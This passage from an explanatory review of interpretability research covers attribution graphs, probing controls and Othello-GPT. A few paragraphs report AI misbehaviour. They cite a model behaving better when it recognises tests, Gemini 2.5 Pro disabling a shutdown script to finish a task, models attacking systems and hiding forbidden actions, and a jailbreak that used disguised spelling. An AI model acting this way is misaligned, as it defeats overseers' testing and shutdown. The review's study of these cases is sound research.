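The short periods rule out 94 but can't distinguish 95 from 85, which has the same last digit. Only the period of 100 separates the two. The short periods therefore determine the last digit, as the last-digit route does, while the period of 100 determines the size, as the size route does.

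The heuristic and trigonometric accounts are therefore mostly compatible. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can be both a heuristic and a thresholded sum of waves. But neither account covers everything. Ameisen and colleagues found features for numbers that start with 9 or 95, which waves of this kind do not describe. They also suspect that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, are by-products of how the model represents numbers.

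It is harder to say how much of the model's addition the Anthropic account covers. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their simplified diagrams were enough to produce the answer, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninformative parts, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

Both accounts could be tested against the model's mistakes. If the model combines an accurate last digit with an approximate size, its mistakes should often be off by exactly 10. For example, if it estimated 36 + 59 as 89, it would answer 85, the nearest number ending in 5, instead of 95. Comparing such predictions with the model's real mistakes would be a more severe test than flipping features, but the attribution graphs provide no way to derive which sums the model will get wrong.

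### What the graphs miss

Addition is one of the successes of attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

One reason is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but does not show how the model picked 1945. Anthropic's later study of wrong answers under harmful intent began to address this by tracing attention scores to pairs of features.

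A graph also covers only one prompt, while a capability extends over many. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger dictionaries made the problem worse, because their features were more specific. Someone who traced only one of the prompts would therefore miss features that do the same job in the others.

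The method fails entirely on some prompts. When a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with odd capitals and spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the refusal back to those words. The transcoder reconstructs unusual text poorly, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use such text.

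The graphs also predict the immediate effects of a change better than the distant ones. One layer after an intervention, the replacement model and the real model responded similarly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew from layer to layer.

Even for addition, the team often mislabelled features when it judged them only by the ordinary texts in which they were active. It labelled a feature that looks up 6 + 9 as one that detects any sum ending in 5, and corrected the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums. Researchers have no such complete list of inputs for checking a feature involved in refusing requests.

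Ameisen and colleagues found that, by their measures, transcoder features were much easier to interpret than the model's own neurons and gave better graphs. Later work on neuron circuits by Arora and colleagues, however, suggests that researchers may be able to trace computations without a replacement model. Research on integer addition has continued in small models trained for the purpose, and Barez and colleagues cite studies of this kind from 2024 and 2026.

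### Why two laboratories changed course

In April 2025, shortly after the addition study, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on track towards something like a highly precise MRI scan of an AI model. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, was also hopeful but less ambitious. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him that July, he no longer expected the field to reverse-engineer models completely.

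In December 2025, his team announced that it had stopped pursuing that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding, and that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. They also think they misjudged their own progress. For much of 2024, the team tried to make sparse autoencoders more accurate at a given sparsity without knowing what a better score would let anyone do. It now judges research by proxy tasks, measurable problems chosen to stand in for a real safety goal.

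Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need a circuit to do this, and sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler ways of finding the direction.

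The team did not always need the model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and does not argue that it should end. One commenter objected that researchers can rarely predict how a major discovery will be useful, and imagined Newton or Darwin having to justify their work in advance. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that if researchers must always beat simpler methods on a task, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it explains nothing. The DeepMind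 team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example when researchers have to find a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey writes that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing models at other levels of detail. His reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people who monitor only written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to investigate why.

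### Can a short explanation be accurate?

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that full reverse engineering was never a realistic aim. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is smaller by a factor of about a billion. If a text that short could capture what the model does, developers should be able to build a far smaller model that does the same.

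The article argues that a summary that left out details would remove the unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. It cites a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components explained the model's performance less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

The argument about size is convincing against a one-paragraph account of a whole model, but less so against an account of one capability. The weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku also store facts, languages and much else, so a short description of how it adds would not show how to shrink the rest of the model. Researchers also don't have to memorise the transcoder's 30 million features, because they can look up the ones that matter for a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, a trained person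 can see the overall picture in one or two hours.

The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. The two-route account of addition is short and explains the answer 98, but not 91. Lindsey and colleagues write that their most consistent finding was how complex the mechanisms are, even for simple prompts, and that a faithful description seems to require an overwhelmingly large graph.

AI Frontiers recommends working from the top down instead, as meteorologists predict the weather without tracking every molecule. Researchers would look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

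Two months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had defended the opposite, bottom-up approach. They argue that top-down methods work well once someone has a hypothesis, but that finding the right one is often the hardest part and will become harder as models grow more capable. For example, a researcher who trusted the model's own description of how it adds would have looked for a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, and acknowledge that their impression of having found things they wouldn't have guessed is subjective, because they didn't write down their guesses beforehand.

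Many researchers still aim for a detailed account. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full time, and names Lucius Bushnaq and Leo Gao among others. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted bracket mistakes, which is the kind of result that would answer the objection about unusual cases. The study of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku produced no similar result.

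## Probes that score well by reading the wrong signal

Training a probe takes much less work than tracing a circuit, but the labelled examples it learns from usually differ in more than the labelled property. A probe can then get a perfect score by detecting one of the other differences instead.

Researchers commonly distinguish three types of reasoning. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions of each type to the language model Qwen3-14B. They trained linear probes to identify each question's type from the model's activations at the last prompt token. The probe at layer 32 of 40 correctly classified 100% of the questions held back from training.

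However, each type of question came from a different benchmark. The deductive questions were logic problems with four possible answers, the inductive ones were science questions with four possible answers, and the abductive ones offered two explanations for a pair of observations. The 250 deductive questions were also the only ones from the logic benchmark, so no score could show whether the probe had learned to recognize deduction or the benchmark.

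Sahoo and colleagues then used the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response to predict the activations by regression, and subtracted the prediction. A new probe trained on what was left scored about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

This drop doesn't rule out separate representations for types of reasoning. A linear probe depends largely on differences between the groups' average activations, and regressing out the benchmark removes those differences whatever their cause. If the model did represent deduction as a direction, the regression would have removed that too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and they have not yet tried the milder test of regressing out only the number of options and the response length. Their experiment does show that the perfect score was not evidence of separate representations.

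They also tested whether the differences between the groups affect the model's answers. For up to 15 questions that the model had got wrong, they added a vector at layer 32 that pointed from the average activation for one type of reasoning to the average for another. The model then got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% for random vectors of the same length. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives

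p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

A targeted vector that was no better than a random one would therefore rank this high more than a quarter of the time. But the test could easily have missed a real effect. With 20 random vectors, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the targeted vector would have had to beat all of them to meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend that researchers report how well a probe predicts the source of each example, repeat the probing after regressing out format, and compare any steering vector with random ones. They also call for benchmarks in which all types of reasoning share the same format, number of options and vocabulary.

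*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognises that it is being tested, and warns that they may instead respond to the typical layout of a benchmark. Developers who relied on such probes could overestimate how much the model understands about its situation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Most words nearly always have the same tag. If a probe can identify a word from its activation, it can memorise each word's usual tag without using any grammatical information from the model.

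To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, because they have nothing to do with grammar. They call this a control task, and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a test text has 1,000 words, 900 of which also appeared in the training text. One probe has memorised the usual part-of-speech tag of each training word. It gets 850 of the familiar words right, missing some that can be either nouns or verbs, and guesses 50 of the 100 new ones correctly. A second probe cannot memorise words but reads a real signal for parts of speech, and it also gets 900 right. If each word is instead given a fixed random tag and both probes are retrained, the first gets all 900 familiar words right and about 2 of the new ones,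 while the second gets about 1 in 45 right across the whole text.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises words | 90.0% | 90.2% | −0.2 points |
| Reads parts of speech | 90.0% | 2.2% | 87.8 points |

Real probes fall in between. Hewitt and Liang tested them on ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's slightly higher accuracy on the real tags may reflect a greater ability to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

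Selectivity also depends on the activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4), so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, which helps a probe on both tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions the method's assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

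A control task with random labels can reveal memorisation, but a confound such as format needs its own control. If Sahoo and colleagues had given each question a random label, their probe could not have predicted the labels of new questions. Its selectivity would have been about 67 points, even if it was detecting only the benchmark. To address such confounds, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests probes on whole types of scenario left out of training, and compares them with a classifier given only the words of the text. In three of its five models, the probes beat this classifier in most layers.

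### How powerful should a probe be?

In the film classifier described earlier, x was +1 or −1 depending on whether a review was favourable, and y depending on whether it was in French. Suppose researchers look for a third property, whether x and y have the same sign. This is true of favourable French reviews and unfavourable English ones. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the other two. A probe with two hidden neurons can compute

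ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y)

which is 2 when the signs match and 0 when they don't. It gets every review right, but the classifier never computes this property. The probe does so itself.

With enough neurons and training examples, a probe can learn anything that can be calculated from the activations. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes that accuracy is uninformative without a baseline. A linear probe is less likely to compute the answer itself, but its failure doesn't show that the information is absent. In the film example, the activations completely determine the answer.

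Trained networks also represent some properties in ways that a linear probe may miss. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a recurrent network that represents a token's position by concentric rings, and no straight line separates an inner ring from an outer one. Even a feature with its own direction can be hard to read if it overlaps with many others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovering features from this overlap, called superposition, can require a nonlinear method.

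According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether to use simple probes or whichever probe performs best, so the study reports both.

Simple probes need baselines too. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) trained linear probes to find the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 4 or 8. They worked perfectly on a trained network, but also on a network with random weights and on the raw digits, because the numbers were written in base 8, where the last digit alone determines these remainders. Similarly, a probe that finds the answer to a sum may be reading the two numbers and adding them itself. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found that every word or number it varied in a question left a trace at the end of the prompt, including an irrelevant number and the name of a colour.

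### Removing what a probe found

None of these controls shows whether the model uses a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and measured how well the model still predicted words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

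In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it got 94% right before any removal:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, basic | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
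| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase more accurately than it could find grammatical relations, but removing the information about phrase starts did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removal hurt those predictions. Six is a small sample, and these results apply only to BERT's last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase-boundary information did lower accuracy slightly.

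The first row of the table is weak evidence, for the opposite reason. To remove grammatical relations, the team had to delete 738 directions, nearly all of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and deleting 738 random ones was almost as harmful. When they gave the correct grammatical relations back to BERT and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so they had removed other information as well.

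Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of these experiments. With the original method, removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing the property did in two of the three. They then tried a more precise method, which removes one direction per label, based on the average activation for that label. Removing grammatical relations then took only 41 directions and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%. This drop was much smaller than before, but it is far better evidence that BERT uses the property, because removing 41 random directions had almost no effect.

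Removing too little is also a problem. Suppose a network stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number makes the probe fail, but a new probe can still read y from the second. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses this example to explain results from small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of 1s. On this task and a similar one, deleting a single probe direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Probes retrained after a single deletion almost always recovered their accuracy, so the small drop does not show that the networks did not need the property. Deleting up to 100 directions one after another removed 78–98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%.

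Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems. They used separately trained probes to score an intervention's completeness, meaning how fully it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which here means how little it changes other properties. They tried to change whether BERT represented the subject as singular or plural in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", without changing how it represented "keys". In the last layer, Elazar and colleagues' removal method scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. A related method, which switches singular to plural instead of removing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

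No method was reliable in every layer, but switching was always more complete than removing. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to removal, because an English noun has to be either singular or plural, so the probes that measured success had never seen activations without that information. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to newer models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reports perfect completeness for a new method of switching.

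### Which letters are in a word?

Language models process tokens instead of letters, yet probes can often recover a word's spelling from their activations. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) examines this in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and draws cautious conclusions.

Suppose a probe finds the last letter of "cat" at the end of a prompt that asks for it. The model may have stored the letter with the word, or the letter may be there only because the prompt asked for it. Acharya and colleagues therefore also probed the word's own tokens in a sentence that only mentioned the word. They used different words for training and testing, and compared each probe with the best guess from simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

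That baseline revealed a mistake in the team's own data. In their first letter-counting test, a word's length alone predicted the right answer 44% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer was right 31% of the time. Length helped because a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. The probes beat the full baseline in only 2 of the 16 models at first, but in 14 after the team chose new examples without these shortcuts.

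Probes could decode a word's first, last and most frequent letters from its own tokens in all 16 models, and about 70% of this signal was present before the first layer. Asking about a letter added a second signal at the end of the prompt, in the later layers, and it was stronger in larger models. For the last letter, the probe on Qwen3-0.6B beat the baseline by 30.7 points at the word and 25.7 at the end of the prompt. On Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, the margins were 34.4 points at the word and 43.4 at the end.

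Larger models might work out the letter when asked, but Acharya and colleagues don't conclude this because the models might instead be combining information from several tokens or making existing information easier for a linear probe to read. They also don't claim that the models use either signal, since they did not intervene on the activations.

They also do not treat the difference between a probe's accuracy and the model's own as knowledge the model fails to express. The probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model saw at most three. For the last letter, this difference shrank from 42 points in the smallest models to 1 in the largest, but the probe was already near 100% in the largest models, so the difference had little room to stay large. On a scale that corrects for this ceiling, the trend failed a test the team had specified in advance, and they dropped the claim.

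### Controls for each claim

A probing result needs different controls depending on which of the four claims it is meant to support. For the claim that a model represents types of reasoning separately, they might look like this:

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| The type is decodable | Use several benchmarks per type and test on a new one; match format and length; compare with random labels, an untrained network and a classifier that sees only the text |
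| The type is causally used | Remove or switch it; train a new probe to check that this worked; check that other properties are unchanged; compare with equally large random changes |
| The steps are known | Intervene on the components that produce the signal and those that read it, and show what each computes |
| The account predicts | Write down which new questions the model will get wrong, and compare with predictions made without the probe |

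Probing every layer is not enough to find the steps. In every pretrained model Jiang tested, the probe worked best at one layer, but deleting its direction did the most damage at another.

A high probe score doesn't guarantee good predictions either. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes could decode sentence structure from language models with how well the models did on targeted grammar tests. Across the 32 models studied, the probe scores did not explain the test results.

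## The board inside Othello-GPT, found by a probe and tested by intervention

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves from the game Othello and then looked for the board in its activations. The moves so far determine what is on every square, so the correct label for each square is clear, whereas researchers who probe a language model for a concept usually have to argue about what counts as the right label. Their study and its follow-ups are the strongest case for probing, because they also tested whether the network uses what the probe finds.

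In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 squares to play on.

The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and the tokens didn't show which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93.29% before.

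Memorisation cannot explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy after choosing one of the four possible opening moves and removing every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Black and white, mine and theirs

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh layer, but at least 25.4% wrong on an untrained network. The untrained network's activations also contain traces of the moves, so this difference suggests that the probes weren't just working out the board from those traces. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board in a non-linear way.

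Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* and changed only the labels. They labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Empty, black, white | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Empty, black, white | 98.7% |
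| Linear | Empty, mine, theirs | 99.6% |

The labels matter this much because a disc's colour depends on two things at once. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then

colour = m × t

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain m and t along separate directions, finding the colour is the same problem as finding whether x and y had the same sign in the film classifier, which only a probe with a hidden layer could solve.

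The 75% fits this explanation. Slightly more than half of the squares are occupied on average over a game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time.

The labels "mine" and "theirs" also suit the task better. The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so a network that uses these labels can apply the same weights on every turn. Nanda and colleagues call this sensible in hindsight and warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Lee and colleagues use the case to argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

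### Editing the board

Amnesic probing had already shown that a property can be easy to decode and still make little difference to a model's predictions. Li and colleagues therefore edited the board inside the network. They chose a position, picked one square and adjusted the activation x in small steps until the probe reported a different disc there:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also use unedited information and can restore the original disc. The team therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards.

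Changing a disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the team took the network's N highest-scoring moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the team left the activations unchanged. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts twice, so 0.12 errors corresponds to about one wrong move in 17 positions.

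In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game can produce. The network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. This is the most convincing result, because the network cannot have learned during training which moves follow from an impossible board. Its later layers must largely compute the legal moves from the contents of the squares.

With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could make the same kind of edit by simple addition:

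x′ = x + αd

The vector d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" at the chosen square. Changing a disc's owner this way gave 0.10 errors on average and erasing a disc gave 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. Using the same direction in every position strengthens the evidence, because a separate search for each position might find an unusual change that happens to produce the right moves.

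These experiments establish two of the four claims about how a model does something, namely that the board is decodable and that the network causally uses it to choose legal moves. The result does not seem specific to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board layout and represented it with similar features.

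### Many local rules

The experiments do not show how the network works out the board. Othello-GPT cannot update the board after every move for a whole game, as a person would. The board at move 30 would depend on the finished board from move 29, which would depend on the one from move 28, and so on. Attention can use only what previous layers have computed, so each update would take at least one more layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that a full game would require about 60 layers, but the network has eight.

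The network identifies empty squares by checking which squares are missing from the list of moves, since a square stays occupied once a player has moved there. Attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves to the current token. Their output points roughly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. The probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this attention step and 98.9% after it.

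It is harder to determine who owns a disc, because discs can change colour many times. Researchers who later traced individual neurons found many local rules for this. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", and it does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Its output is wrong when B4 or C4 is actually "mine", but later layers usually correct the error.

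The step from the board to legal moves looks similar. Neurons in three of the later layers almost perfectly detect about 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Removing one of these neurons typically lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the network does not rely on any one of them. The researchers could not rule out a more compact procedure alongside the local rules.

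The network may not always need the complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer in which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer in which the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the top moves sometimes became legal before the probes could read the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the board representation after move 30 still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use the board along with other ways of finding legal moves.

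### Learning new tasks from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such networks have a world model in a more demanding sense. They define a world model as a set of states behind the data, such as the possible boards in Othello. Someone who thinks in terms of boards and learns a new fact about a position will apply it to every sequence of moves that leads to it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks generalise in the same way.

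They trained their own networks on 20 million Othello games, then made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, so that different move sequences leading to the same board always had the same label. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and measured two things on new sequences:

respecting the board = how often sequences with the same board get the same answer

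distinguishing boards = 1 − how often sequences with different boards get the same answer

Both scores are rescaled so that 0 means an uninformative network and 1 means a perfect one. All the sequences came from rearrangements of the same ten opening moves, so a network could not score well just by recognising which moves had occurred.

The table compares a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves with one that started the new tasks from random weights. The last column comes from a separate test with much more training data, in which the network had to identify which colour had more discs.

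| Transformer | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards | Majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Trained on Othello | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |

The trained transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but training had not made it more likely to treat identical boards alike. Training had also made it worse at telling different boards apart, partly because it tended to group boards with the same legal moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.458 when they had the same legal moves and 0.625 when their legal moves differed. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, the boards it got wrong also often had the correct legal moves.

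However, the random labels could lower the second score even if the board representation were perfect. If the network encodes each square separately, two boards that differ by one disc have nearly identical representations, and a network that learns from few examples will tend to give them the same answer even when their labels differ. This would not explain why sequences leading to the same board often got different answers.

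The majority-colour results favour the trained network much more clearly. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores on their test also learned such tasks better, but the two transformers in the table do not fit that pattern. Training on Othello evidently taught the network something useful about the board, even though not everything it learned afterwards was based on the board. These results are compatible with the editing experiments, which tested only how the board affects the choice of legal moves.

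Vafa and colleagues found a sharper failure in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and its predictions of planets' positions explained over 99.99% of the variance. Newton's law says that the force between a sun and a planet is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The team trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all.

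A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from every sample. It had an advantage over the transformer, which could not infer a planet's mass from the positions because that mass hardly affects the orbit. The team partly made up for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the training data. A planet's mass also stays constant along its orbit, so not knowing it cannot explain why the formulas got the effect of distance wrong.

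### Why the map has to be simple

The editing experiments depend on a map between activations and boards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what happens when researchers place no limit on how complicated such a map can be. They study a common way of testing whether a network carries out an algorithm. A reversible map φ turns an activation h into a new list of variables, one of which should match a step in the algorithm. Researchers replace that variable with its value from another input and convert the list back:

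h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with one variable replaced)

If the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same replacement, the test counts as a success.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ is unrestricted, any network that solves a task can pass this test perfectly for any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that different inputs produce different activations, that every layer has activations leading to each possible answer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

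The proof works because φ can compute the whole algorithm itself, so the network does not need to perform any step of it. If every input produces a different activation, φ can recover the input from the activation and then calculate whatever the algorithm requires. φ⁻¹ can then return an activation that the rest of the network happens to turn into the desired answer.

The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data, but Sutter and colleagues found some. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Language models with random weights could not do this task at all, but with a flexible φ they passed the test 100% of the time for an algorithm that solves it. With a linear φ, only a fully trained model came close to passing.

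The result does not undermine the Othello experiments, because Nanda and colleagues changed the model's representation of the board by adding one fixed direction for each change to a square. But it shows how much the evidence from those experiments depends on that restriction. Even Li and colleagues' non-linear probe was far less flexible than an unrestricted map, and it did poorly on an untrained network.

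Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give a reason to expect linear representations in transformers. Attention values and the final scores are linear functions of the residual stream, so any feature that these parts read must be available in linear form. They also trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its linear output layer. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe for the answer reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

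The argument covers only features that a linear part of the network reads directly, and an MLP can combine others non-linearly. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that all features are linear from the claim that some are. Researchers have found counterexamples to the claim that all are, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The claim that some are is almost impossible to refute, since someone can always look for another linear feature. Researchers therefore have to justify the assumption of a linear map for each feature, and successful edits are good evidence for it.

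### Editing concepts in language models

Sakata, Ito and colleagues applied both tests, decoding and editing, to facts such as "Paris is part of France" in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026). They studied five domains in four language models and kept only facts that the models answered correctly as multiple-choice questions. For each domain and level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from a model's representation of an item to its later representation of the category above it. Inverting this map gave them a direction for each category.

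They decoded a fact by choosing the category whose direction best matched the item's activation. They edited it by subtracting the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" in every layer and adding the one for "part of Germany". They counted the edit as a success if the model then assigned a higher probability to "Germany" than to "France". Each cell below gives the share of facts decoded correctly, then the share of successful edits.

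| Model | Organisations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% / 75% | 90% / 65% | 69% / 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% / 52% | 75% / 53% | 53% / 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% / 52% | 81% / 35% | 62% / 19% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90% / 46% | 80% / 12% | 58% / 12% |

For organisms, decoding worked about equally well in Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B, but edits succeeded about three times as often in the smaller model. As with ablation, a failed edit is inconclusive, but successful edits are unlikely to be accidents. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits of the same length in random directions worked 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for edits in the chosen directions.

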